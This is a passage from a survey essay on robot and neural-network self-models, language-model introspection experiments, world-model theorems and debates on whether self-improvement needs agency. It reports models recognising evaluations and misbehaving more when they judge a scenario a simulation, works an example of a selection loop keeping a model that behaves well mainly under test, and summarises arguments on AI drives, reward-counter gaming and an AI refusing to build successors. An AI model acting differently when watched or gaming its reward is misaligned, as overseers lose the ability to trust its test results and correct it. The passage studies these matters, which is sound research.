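Later robots learned about their bodies from cameras. In 2022, Lipson and three colleagues trained a model to predict from a robot's joint angles which points in space its body will occupy. *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) notes that this model can't directly give the position of a particular part, such as the forearm. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) describes a visual method that needs clean silhouettes of the robot against a white background, and adds steps to remove noise and clutter.

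Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, warn that a model can match images of a robot and still be wrong about how the robot moves. For example, if a smooth cylindrical arm rotates around its own axis, its outline stays the same while the tool at its end turns. They therefore use images to learn the robot's appearance and separate measurements of the tip's position to locate its joints. On a real six-jointed arm, their model predicted the tip's position with a median error of 6.4 mm, compared with 11.7 mm for the standard model after calibration.

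These visual self-models come from input-output fitting, with joint angles as the input and an image or a shape as the output. The same procedure could learn the shape of any other machine from its joint angles and pictures of it.

*Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026) describes a humanoid that has to locate itself in a scene with several bodies, including people and other robots, when its own body isn't labeled. It compares its 29 joint angles and the direction it is facing with each visible shape, and selects the one that matches. It then trains a model of its body on the selected images and uses the model to reach for targets and avoid collisions.

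Without this step, the humanoid might fit its joint angles to another robot's body and learn a meaningless mapping. Self-location is therefore useful here, but only because other robots may be in view. The designers could have avoided the problem by placing the robot alone in front of the camera.

### Networks that predict their own activity

A neural network can also learn to predict part of its own internal activity. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, tested how this affects networks that classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), objects in small photographs (CIFAR-10), or film reviews as positive or negative (IMDB).

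Each network had to give the right answer and also predict its hidden activations, the numbers that its inner units produce while processing an input. Write a for the n activations to predict, â for the network's predictions, and L_c for the usual classification loss. Training then lowers

L = w_c L_c + (w_s/n) ‖â − a‖²,

where w_c and w_s set the importance of the two tasks.

The predictions and the activations both depend on the network's weights, so training can reduce the second term either by improving the predictions or by making the activations easier to predict. Suppose a single unit has activation a = 10 and the network predicts 0.9a. The squared error is (9 − 10)² = 1. Improving the prediction to 0.95a would reduce the error to 0.25, and so would halving the activation to 5.

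Premakumar and colleagues expected the second effect to make networks simpler. One of their two measures of simplicity was the spread of the weights in the final layer. A narrow spread means that many weights are close to zero and contribute little.

The other was the real log canonical threshold, or RLCT, which roughly measures how many parameters matter to the network's performance. The parameter settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum form a region. As ε shrinks, the region's volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the RLCT. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc with area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is just w₁², w₂ doesn't affect it, and the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2.

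Both measures were generally lower on all three tasks in networks that predicted themselves. The researchers removed the self-prediction outputs before measuring, so the networks they compared had the same structure. Giving more importance to self-prediction usually reduced the RLCT further, though the spread of weights on CIFAR-10 did not follow this pattern. The paper shows the size of these effects only in graphs.

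Accuracy mostly stayed the same or fell slightly. It rose a little on film reviews, but the two smallest digit networks largely failed to learn their main task when self-prediction had too much weight. Becoming simpler rarely improved the networks' answers, although simpler networks can be better at handling new data.

It is also unclear whether this is self-modelling in an interesting sense. In the digit and film-review networks, the layer that predicts the activations receives them as its direct input, so it could get a perfect score by copying that input. In a follow-up post, *self prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, the researchers reply that the layer moves toward copying but doesn't reach it, and that the effects persist when the network has to predict earlier layers.

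The post also distinguishes self-prediction from weight decay, a standard technique that simplifies networks by shrinking their weights. If A contains the activations, W the weights that predict them, and I the matrix that copies its input unchanged, the gradients with respect to W are

2(W − I)AAᵀ for self-prediction, and 2λW for weight decay,

where λ now sets the strength of the decay. Self-prediction therefore pulls the weights toward copying by an amount that depends on the data, while weight decay pulls them toward zero regardless of the data.

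This shows that the two techniques differ, but not that the benefit comes from a network predicting *itself*. The experiments compared self-predicting networks only with networks that had no extra task. Another experiment could train a network to predict a different network's activations on the same inputs. If it became as simple as a self-predicting network, the benefit would come from having a second task.

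Nor did any of these networks improve itself over repeated rounds, since each learned from a fixed dataset.

### Attention schemas

Premakumar and colleagues suggest that a network that learns to predict itself also becomes easier for others to predict. The idea comes from a co-author, the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, who proposes that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, called an attention schema. In his theory, people use this model to control their attention and to understand what others are attending to.

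Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for similar benefits in transformers, the type of network used in modern language models. A transformer's attention is a set of scores that determine how much each part of an input affects the processing of the other parts. Some of their networks had an extra module that predicted the network's own attention and could switch off some of the scores.

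The networks first learned to classify pictures. The researchers then recorded the attention of one network, the sender, and shuffled half the recordings. Another network, the receiver, had to learn to tell real recordings from shuffled ones. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| | Receiver with schema | Receiver without schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Sender without schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

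A schema in the receiver helped somewhat, but one in the sender helped much more. Farrell and colleagues conclude that the schema mainly made a network's attention easier for others to read. But the extra module also set some attention scores to zero, which left gaps in the recordings. Shuffling may be easier to spot in a pattern with gaps, whether or not the sender can predict its own attention. Testing a sender that has the same module but no training in self-prediction would separate the two explanations.

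The researchers checked whether the schema helped only by making the network more complex. They retrained networks with and without schemas on a second picture-classification task and found no significant difference. This is evidence against a general advantage in learning new tasks, though they calculated that the test's power was only 11%. The result also doesn't explain the gaps, because they could help with recognising attention without helping to classify pictures.

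In a final experiment, two networks coloured a picture together. On each turn they chose pixels without seeing each other's current choice, and earned a shared reward of

R = 0.5 × (new pixels) / (1 + 1.7 × (overlapping pixels)).

Painting 100 new pixels earns 2.8 points with ten overlaps and 5.3 with five, so predicting the partner helps. Over 15 repetitions, pairs in which both networks had a schema averaged 2.04 points, pairs in which only one did averaged 1.91, and pairs without schemas averaged 1.76.

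In the mixed pairs, the network with the schema coloured few pixels, while its partner coloured more and more. Farrell and colleagues infer that the schema made that network more predictable. But a network that colours little is also easier to avoid, so its partner may have succeeded without learning to predict its attention. Being predictable can help a team, but it wouldn't by itself help a system find better ways to learn.

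### Comparing self-prediction with other uses of the same capacity

Stricter controls have produced less encouraging results. Xie (2026), in *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, trained small simulated animals to find food and avoid predators. Some had modules that predicted the animal's future internal states, estimated its confidence, and tracked a sense of how much was happening. In one version the animal could use or ignore these signals, while in another they directly affected its decisions, for example by making it explore more when its confidence was low.

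The hardest of the long tests added noisy senses, poisonous food and predators that changed their behaviour. Xie ran each version 20 times and divided the food eaten by the number of deaths:

| Version | Average food per death |
|---|---|
| Self-monitoring, optional signals | 0.90 |
| Self-monitoring, signals built into decisions | 1.08 |
| Same modules, trained on random targets | 0.98 |
| No self-monitoring | 1.03 |
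| No self-monitoring, larger network | 1.18 |

The self-monitoring versions did not significantly outperform the plain animal, and simply making the network larger gave the highest average. When the signals were optional, the animals learned to ignore them. In one typical run, the confidence estimate stayed close to 0.47 throughout. Xie explains that the modules calculated their signals from information the animal already had, so the signals added little new information.

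The animals were small, and 20 runs are too few to rule out a modest benefit. An approximate 95% interval for the difference between built-in self-monitoring and no self-monitoring is −0.16 to 0.26. Still, the results show that a module can get better at predicting its own system without improving the system's behaviour.

A related technique trains a network to predict its own next internal representation as it acts. According to *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025), the technique was crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others. The representation mostly encodes the surroundings, so the technique is closer to building a world model than a self-model.

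*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) applies something like Bongard's method to a network's internal parts. The system disables or replaces some of its components, observes the effect, and learns to predict the effects of changes it hasn't tried. In an artificial network with 24 components, increasing the paired tests from 4 to 56 reduced the average prediction error from 0.034 to 0.015.

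The system then had to choose which components to change. Using the self-model reduced its shortfall from the best choice by about 32% compared with choosing at random. But the self-model was not significantly better than a simpler method that stored the results of past tests and combined them directly.

The self-model helped most when components could replace each other. For example, disabling either of two components might have no effect, while disabling both ruins the network's performance. Adding the two separate effects would predict no loss, but a model that has learned that the components back each other up can predict the failure. The self-model was much worse at identifying components that only work well together.

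Tomaszewski also tried choosing informative tests instead of random ones, but this didn't make learning more efficient. Choosing informative movements helped Bongard's robot a great deal, though. This may be because the robot had explicit candidate models of its body, and their disagreements showed which tests would be useful, while Tomaszewski chose tests using a rule of thumb based partly on how similar the components were.

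The closest of these experiments to self-improvement is *SoftModel* (2026), which tested whether a small model could use information about its own weaknesses to direct its learning. The model's estimates of where it was likely to be wrong pointed to real errors in all three runs. The model could also check whether its answers changed correctly when the input changed, such as whether doubling the sides of a square multiplied its area by four. This check predicted errors on new kinds of problems better than a standard measure of sensitivity to small disturbances.

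Using this knowledge to improve was much harder. Teaching the model about the points it was uncertain of made it worse in two of three runs. Self-quizzing beat replaying old material in only one run, and self-study did not close a measured gap in the model's abilities within the training allowed. MAGELLAN did benefit from predicting its own success, possibly because it practised goals on which its chance of success was changing. The failed teaching in *SoftModel* instead targeted the points of greatest uncertainty, and a learner can be uncertain about something because it isn't yet ready to learn it.

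## Self-knowledge and awareness that arise from training

Researchers deliberately gave those robots and small networks self-models. But ordinary input-output fitting could also produce a self-model if having one helps a system do what training rewards. A 2025 theorem establishes something similar for models of the world, and experiments suggest that language models pick up some knowledge of themselves that nobody set out to teach them.

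### Capable agents encode a model of their world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that agents need an internal model of the world to reliably achieve a wide range of goals. This contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour doesn't need an internal model because the world is its own best model.

An "agent" here is any rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, and the chance that an action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent can see which state it is in and doesn't choose its actions at random.

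A goal is either a series of subgoals, such as going to a door, pushing it and coming back, or a choice between several such series. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest series. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, for example, it must succeed at least 90% as often as the best possible agent.

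Write P for the true chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Someone who can observe only the agent's choices can then calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method offers the agent choices that depend on P. Suppose a push opens a sticking door 30% of the time. The agent will push it ten times and must choose between two goals, having the door open at most r times or having it open more than r times. The two options start with different actions, so the agent's first action reveals its choice. When r is 2, "more than r" is more likely to succeed, by 62% to 38%. When r is 3, "at most r" is more likely to succeed, by 65% to 35%. A perfect agent therefore switches from "more than r" to "at most r" when r rises from 2 to 3. It would switch there only if the door's chance of opening were between about 26% and 36%.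 With 100 pushes, that range shrinks to about one percentage point.

An imperfect agent reveals less, but longer goals make up for this. If the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as a perfect one (δ = 0.9), the error bound for the door falls from about 20 percentage points at a depth of 100 to 2 at a depth of 10,000. Rare events are harder to recover, so even a competent agent can be badly wrong about them. If a push breaks the hinge once in 1,000 tries, the bound allows an error almost five times as large as the true chance, even with δ = 0.1 and a depth of 100.

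Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents that broke their assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

The result does not hold for short-sighted agents, whose goals all concern what happens immediately after their first action. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work. If pushing opens the door more often than pulling, it pushes, whether pushing works 30% or 90% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover P from such an agent's choices, even if it always chooses perfectly.

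The theorem shows that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, but not that the agent plans with it. Richens and colleagues say this, and add that they can't draw deeper conclusions about what the agent knows.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments they can't fully see. For randomising agents, the proof requires δ to be below 1/2. An agent that tosses a coin to decide between "at most r" and "more than r" succeeds half the time, at least half as often as a perfect agent, but its choices give no information about the door.

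The extension to partly hidden environments is stranger, because the best strategy in the proof is to make one informed choice at the start and then move at random, since there is no penalty for taking a long time. The agent needs to know the odds but not where it is. Cifuentes points out that it can achieve a goal without knowing it has done so, because the goals refer to the true state of the world and not to what the agent sees.

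### From a world model to a self-model

The theorem doesn't show that competent agents have self-models. It treats the agent as separate from its environment, and the probabilities it recovers describe what the world does after an action. They don't include how likely the agent is to choose that action, or how often it makes mistakes.

However, some facts about an agent could count as part of its environment. Suppose a warehouse robot sometimes drops crates because its gripper slips. If the environment's states include whether the crate is on the floor, the chance of a slip is one of the probabilities the theorem covers. The robot's behaviour would then encode a fact about its own ability, because someone could work out its drop rate from its choices between carrying ten crates with at most r drops and carrying ten with more than r.

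*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a related theorem about facts that the agent can't observe directly. The agent has to act well in several environments without being told which one it is in. If two environments require different actions in the same visible situation, a nearly optimal agent's memory must distinguish them when the agent reaches that situation.

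The hidden difference could lie in the agent's own body. Suppose a robot always comes to a ditch, which it should jump if its motors are strong and walk around if they are weak. A wrong choice lowers its score by 10 points, and its average score is within 1 point of the best possible with either kind of motor. If points aren't discounted for delay, the robot can choose wrongly at most 10% of the time. Anyone who could read its memory at the ditch and knew how it acts on that memory could therefore tell which motors it has at least 90% of the time. The robot must have found out something about itself, though its memory might represent this only as "ditches like this are too wide".

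Yamin and colleagues stress that distinguishing two environments doesn't mean being able to predict them. They prove that someone could decode from the memory how an environment responds to actions only if it also holds enough information to estimate the value of certain test goals.

These arguments don't extend easily to a system that improves itself. Both theorems assume that the relevant probabilities stay fixed while the agent acts. A robot learning to grip better drops objects less often over time, so a model of its drop rate that was accurate last week may be wrong today. An agent also can't contain a complete model of an environment that includes the agent, a limit discussed in work on embedded agency. At most, the theorems suggest that broadly competent agents will encode stable facts about themselves that affect which action is best.

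The forum post *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* gives a different reason to expect self-models. A chess player who has left a piece undefended may do best to move quickly and look relaxed, so that the opponent won't look for a mistake. To do this, the player has to predict what the opponent will infer from the player's behaviour. The post argues that training a language model to satisfy users similarly rewards it for working out what they expect of it, which encourages it to form a model of itself. If so, Byrnes's premise that a strong predictor can lack a self is harder to defend. But the model might learn what users expect of "the assistant" as it would learn what readers expect of a fictional detective, without modelling itself. The post doesn't test its argument, so studying what trained models can do is more informative.

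### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a language model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They asked questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?" and then ran the model on the original prompt to get the true answer. The models had to reply without writing out reasoning.

Before any special training, the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They trained other models on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, and tested everyone on new sets of prompts:

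| Predictor | Predicting Llama 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did. On average, the models were right 49% of the time about themselves and 34% of the time about each other. Because each model predicted both, this gap cannot be explained by GPT-4o's greater general ability or by one model being easier to predict. The experiments with self-editing agents did not include such a comparison.

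Another experiment is more relevant to self-improvement, because a system that keeps changing needs to keep its self-knowledge up to date. Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own behaviour and trained it to imitate 1,000 answers from a Claude model. This also changed how it answered other prompts. With no further training in self-prediction, the model made predictions that matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

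The model probably predicts its own answers by simulating itself. To predict the second character of an answer, it may work out the answer internally and then read off the character, much as a person would multiply 7 by 8 to say whether their answer would be even. Its predictions stay up to date when the model changes because the changed model makes them. The model would not need a separate self-model, and the ability would have little practical use, since anyone can find out what a model would answer by running it.

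Self-simulation would also explain the limits of this ability. When asked to predict features of their longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review or the name of a story's main character, the models did no better than guessing the most common answer. They also had no special insight into whether they would give in when a user asked, "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time. To improve itself, a system needs to know things like which kinds of long task it tends to fail and when it abandons a correct answer.

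*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises an objection to tests of this kind. Two models with different training may generalise differently from the same examples, and the way a model generalises may happen to suit its own behaviour. Llama could then predict its own behaviour best without using any information about its internal states. A fairer test would compare Llama with a nearly identical model that behaves slightly differently.

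### Describing habits that nobody described

Models can also describe habits they learned only from examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to behave in particular ways, such as writing insecure code. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* reports that these models could then describe their habits, with statements such as "The code I write is insecure."

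This is closer to useful self-knowledge than predicting a second character, because it concerns a general weakness that a system could correct. But anyone who read the training examples could reach the same conclusion about the model. Binder and colleagues define introspection as knowledge of facts that nobody could work out from the training data, so by their definition this is inference rather than introspection. It still supports the idea that self-knowledge can be a by-product of fitting, since the models learned to write a certain kind of code and could then describe it too.

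Awareness of being tested may be another by-product of training. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that a model's rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during a training run. The run focused on capabilities and was not meant to teach the model to recognise tests.

Recognising a test can involve self-location, if the model concludes that it is the system under examination. But it might only require a good sense of which documents look contrived, and a human reader of the same prompt could often tell too. Either way, recognising a test can affect what a model does. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* describes tests by Google DeepMind in which Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised that a scenario was artificial. The model avoided unethical behaviour when it thought the scenario was a trap, but was more willing to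 misbehave when it thought the scenario was a puzzle or simulation.

This kind of self-knowledge could make self-improvement less reliable. Suppose a loop keeps whichever version scores highest on a safety test. Version A behaves well 90% of the time, both in tests and in ordinary use. Version B behaves well 99% of the time when it recognises a test and 70% of the time otherwise, and it recognises 80% of tests. B scores 0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 70 = 93.2% against A's 90%, so the loop keeps B, even though B behaves worse in ordinary use.

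### Noticing a planted thought

A model's statements about itself might come entirely from human writing about inner life. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore changed the internal states of Claude models directly and checked whether the models' reports changed to match. Lindsey works at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

He first recorded a model's activations when someone asked it about a word such as "bread", and subtracted its average activations for other words. This left a pattern that roughly represents bread. He then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its processing, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before the concept had appeared in its output, named the right concept, and remained coherent.

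The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded only about 20% of the time with the best settings. But luck would very rarely produce the right word, and in 100 trials without an injected thought, the publicly released models never claimed to detect one. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions. In one failed trial, after Lindsey injected "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

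In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's response and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into its earlier activations, the model tended to accept the word as intended and sometimes made up a reason for it. It seems to have based its answer partly on those earlier activations. A system could use a similar check to distinguish its own decisions from errors introduced by the surrounding program.

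Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that models in such experiments are monitoring themselves. They argue that introspection in a strong sense requires a model to use information not available from its input and to represent something *about* its own internal states, such as "my normal processing has changed". A simple alarm that prints "my activations have changed" whenever the activations are unusually large would meet the first condition but not the second.

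Lindsey's trials either contained an injection or were normal, so a model could do well by noticing that something was odd. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept, but they left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, two openly available models that had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, both often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. Even when given a separate option for manipulation through the prompt, the models couldn't reliably distinguish it from injection.

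The same paper re-examines experiments in which models seemed to predict patterns in their own activations. In one, a model had to judge how strongly it held a fact, such as the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. Llama 3 70B was 46% accurate, while a simple classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 50%. The model could therefore have done the task using what it knew about France and Rome, without consulting its own beliefs.

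Other replications also suggest that the ability is real but shallow. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found evidence that open models can detect injections, beyond what their controls could explain. But the models could not reliably identify the injected concept, and the results depended heavily on the prompt's wording. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that Llama 70B's accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.9% when the researchers gave it a document about introspection, while the same kind of document helped a Qwen model.

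### When the information appears

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) examined how such abilities develop during training. The study used OLMo 3 32B, a language model whose developers have published versions from many stages of training. The researchers altered the model's activations on one of nine numbered sentences as it read them, then asked it to identify that sentence. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the same sentence from the model's activations.

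Early in training, after 8.4 billion words and word-pieces, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, but the model's own answers were no better than chance. By the end of pretraining, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. The information was present in the model long before its answers reflected it. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time.

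Rubin and colleagues didn't train OLMo to answer questions about its activations, so its ability to report on them is a by-product of learning to predict text. But the alteration left a trace so obvious that a simple classifier could find it in an untrained network, so a model could report it without broad access to its own workings. The success rate also fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when they altered the activations a few layers later.

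Lindsey found no net ability to detect and name injected concepts in models that had only been pretrained. His task is harder, since the model has to decide whether a concept was injected and then name it. Macar, Yang and colleagues studied a similar task in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). Rubin and colleagues report that Macar's team traced yes-or-no detection to a later stage of training, in which models learn which answers people prefer. Pretraining may therefore make information about a model's own states accessible, and later training may teach the model to use some of it in conversation.

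### Does self-knowledge help a model improve?

These experiments tested models' reports and predictions about themselves, which the models didn't use to change how they learn. None of the experiments measured whether models that know more about themselves are better at improving themselves. The results therefore support the claim that input-output fitting can produce some self-knowledge, but they don't show that this knowledge contributes to improvement.

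The self-prediction experiment suggests a way to test whether self-knowledge helps a model improve itself. Researchers could train one copy of a model on 30,000 facts about its own behaviour and another on 30,000 facts about a different model's behaviour, then have both try to improve their own harnesses with the same tools and computing budget. If the first copy made more progress, self-knowledge would be the likely reason, since both had the same amount of extra training.

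The effect may be small, since training in self-prediction didn't consistently improve the models' scores on broader tests of self-knowledge or clearly help them coordinate with copies of themselves. A better version of the experiment would teach the model facts that matter for improvement, such as which kinds of programming task it usually gets wrong. But a log of past failures could supply the same facts, so the experiment should also include a third copy that is given only the log.

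### Two kinds of awareness

In 1995, the philosopher Ned Block distinguished the access sense of awareness, which concerns report and control, from the phenomenal sense, which is felt experience. Lindsey's experiments offer some evidence of awareness in the access sense. When Opus 4.1 correctly names an injected concept, information about its internal state has become available for report. Models also showed some control over their states. When Lindsey told them to think about aquariums while copying out an unrelated sentence, their activations represented aquariums more strongly than when he told them not to, though the concept was more active than usual in both cases.

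The experiments provide much less evidence about felt experience. In some trials, a model claimed to have an emotional reaction to the injection. Lindsey says his experiments can't confirm such claims, and he doesn't try to establish whether the models have subjective experience. A model that learned from human writing would probably describe feelings whether or not it had any.

Some theories of consciousness make predictions about a system's structure, so researchers can test them without relying on the system's own reports. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed one of these, global workspace theory, in the 1980s. It holds that the brain contains many specialised processes that mostly work separately, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace with limited capacity and is broadcast to all of them. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported evidence of a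 global workspace in a language model.

Findings like this can be disputed in several ways. A network may share information widely without the limited capacity and competition for entry that the theory describes. The theory may also be wrong about consciousness. Supporters of a rival theory, integrated information theory, hold that experience depends on the hardware's physical structure, so a program on an ordinary computer would have none, however it handled information. And a workspace isn't necessarily a form of self-knowledge, because everything in it could be about things other than the system itself, such as bread or chess.

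A workspace could still help a system improve. Suppose our chess program's blunder forecast is available only to the routine that manages its clock. The program will spend more time on risky positions during games, but it won't practise them more. If every routine had access to the forecast, the one that plans training could use it too. This advantage comes from sharing information, and an engineer could provide it by writing the forecast to a file that all the routines read.

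### Could improvement depend on experience?

One argument that self-improving AI needs a model of itself starts from human learning. People can drive a familiar route without paying attention, but they usually have to concentrate to learn a new skill or break a bad habit. A system that keeps improving must constantly do new things and correct its habits. If people need conscious attention to do this, perhaps machines do too.

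The usual reply is to list what conscious attention does for a learner and ask whether each job requires conscious experience. Attention helps people notice errors, keep them in mind, connect them with other knowledge and try something different. In Absolute Zero, a Python interpreter finds the errors. In the hyperagents, a memory file stores conclusions about earlier versions, and a language model uses them to plan the next edit. Each job can be described without mentioning experience, and a mechanism that fits the description can do it.

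Training can also take the place of motivation. People often improve because failure hurts. AlphaZero's training changes its weights when its predictions are wrong, which has the effect a painful defeat might have on a person, whether or not the program feels anything.

AlphaZero does not prove that a system can improve without having experiences. Most people assume that it has none, but nobody has a test that could confirm this. Evolution is a safer example, because there is little reason to think that natural selection itself has experiences, even if many organisms do.

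Lerchner argues that new basic concepts require an experiencing agent. This argument is harder to answer with a list of jobs. In his view, the interpreter and the memory file work only because people have already decided what counts as a program, an error or a score.

A critic can reply that a network trained on raw measurements also forms categories nobody gave it, and that researchers can test the value of those categories by checking whether they improve the network's predictions. Lerchner's defenders could answer that people chose the measurements and the test. To settle the matter, the defenders would have to say in advance which discovery would count as a new basic concept. If a system without experience then made that discovery, their view would be wrong. But they could instead conclude that the system had experience after all, and nobody could show they were mistaken without an independent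 test for experience.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a system could do all the jobs without having experience. Functionalists think that a system with the right organisation has experience because of that organisation. If they are right, a sufficiently capable self-improving system might be conscious, but its designers would not have to add consciousness separately. If a system can do the jobs without experience, it can also improve without it. Experience would be an extra requirement only if it did something for improvement that no unconscious mechanism could do. None of the arguments here identifies such a thing, apart from Lerchner's disputed case of new concepts.

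## Whether self-improvement needs an agent

Whether a system needs a motive to improve is a separate question from whether it needs experience. A motive to improve is different from the ability to improve, and a system can have either without the other. Still, people rarely spend years getting better at something they don't care about, and much of the early writing on AI risk assumed that a capable machine would choose to improve itself. Such a machine would be an agent in the strict sense, because it would select actions by their expected effect on a goal.

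### Why most goals favour improvement

The best-known argument that AI systems will want to improve comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*. He describes several "drives", which are tendencies he expects in advanced systems of any design unless designers counteract them. The drive to self-improve follows from four steps:

1. An intelligent system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal.
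2. One thing it can do is change its own software or hardware.
3. A change that makes it faster, or better at learning, helps with everything it does from then on.
4. Almost any goal therefore gives it a reason to make such changes.

Suppose a chess robot wants to win as many games as it can. It has time for 1,000 more games and would win half of them. If it used the time for 100 of those games to rewrite its search routine, its win rate would rise to 60%, and it would win 540 games instead of 500. With time for only 400 games, however, the rewrite would leave it with 180 wins instead of 200. The rewrite increases total wins only if the robot has time for more than 600 games, so the argument is strongest for goals that extend far into the future.

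Omohundro (2009) argues in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference presentation, that agents will also want self-models. If a game-playing robot accidentally changed its goal while rewriting itself, it could work against its present goal for the rest of its existence, so it will want to understand itself in detail before it changes anything. Here the self-model protects the goal but isn't what makes the robot play better, since a careless rewrite of the search routine could raise the win rate just as much as a careful one.

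A system's motive to change itself can also lead to changes that don't improve it. Omohundro imagines a robot whose goal is to maximize an internal count of its wins. The robot has a strong motive to change itself, but it can raise the count without playing, and an outside observer would see no improvement.

AlphaZero chose moves in order to win, and it could improve without having a goal of becoming a better player. Evolution can produce improvements without having any goals. A chess robot that couldn't edit or retrain itself would have a reason to improve but no way to do so. Agency can therefore give a system a reason to improve, but Omohundro's argument doesn't show that improvement requires agency.

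### Why an agent might refuse

The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that agency could even prevent improvement. He imagines an AI that earns credit for each paperclip it makes. If it builds a more capable AI with a copy of this goal, the new AI will seek credit for its own paperclips. The two will then compete for resources, and the new AI will be better at competing.

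The first AI could try to give its successor a goal they really share. But it would then have to make sure the successor pursued this goal in acceptable ways, which is the same problem people face when they build AI. Salib thinks this difficulty remains even if the AI modifies its own code instead of building a separate machine.

Salib argues that whether an AI refuses to improve itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and controlling what the improved version will want. An AI with the first two but not the third has a reason to stop. People can already see the danger but haven't worked out how to control what an improved AI will want. Salib therefore predicts that progress would plateau for a time at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way."

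People currently decide whether to train the next model. AlphaZero, for example, could not refuse to be trained. A system needs a goal and some foresight to treat its successor as a rival, so a system without them has one fewer obstacle to self-improvement.

### Improvement as a set of services

Omohundro and Salib both picture a system that decides what to do about itself. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, thinks this picture is misleading, because AI can improve AI without any one system improving itself. His argument has three steps:

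1. If AI keeps advancing, it will be able to automate or speed up every task that people do.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are such tasks.
3. AI will therefore speed up all of AI research, including the research that makes AI better at research.

These tasks include developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network architectures and designing chips. They are loosely connected, and none requires a system that can do everything. Suppose one service searches for better training algorithms and another uses them to train new models. Developers then use one of the new models to run the search. The search gets better each round, though each service only finishes its task and stops. Drexler calls this improvement "systemic, not internal to distinct systems or agents."

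Drexler points out that people learn from their own experience and then act on it, while AI developers can separate learning from acting. A company can pool the experience of a fleet of self-driving cars, train a new version centrally and send it to every car, without any car modifying itself. He expects this to work better than self-modification in many practical applications, because it uses more data and produces stable versions that developers can test before release.

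Services like these also lack Omohundro's motive. A translation program with one document to finish, like the chess robot with few games left, would delay its job by spending time improving itself, however intelligent it was. Drexler accepts that goals of indefinite scope could create the motive.

Drexler's first premise covers every human task, including deciding what to research. In 2019, he expected choosing research topics to depend on human insight for some time. If AI took over this work, part of the system would choose projects by their expected effect on progress, and that part would be an agent in the strict sense. Drexler can accept this because his services include agents with limited tasks. He rejects the need for a general-purpose agent that transforms itself. His argument supports that position much better than it supports the claim that the whole process could run without any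 agents.

### Why tools might lose to agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that agent AIs will outcompete tool AIs. It mainly argues against Holden Karnofsky's suggestion that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates a route and leaves the driving to the user. Gwern's objections also apply to much of Drexler's model.

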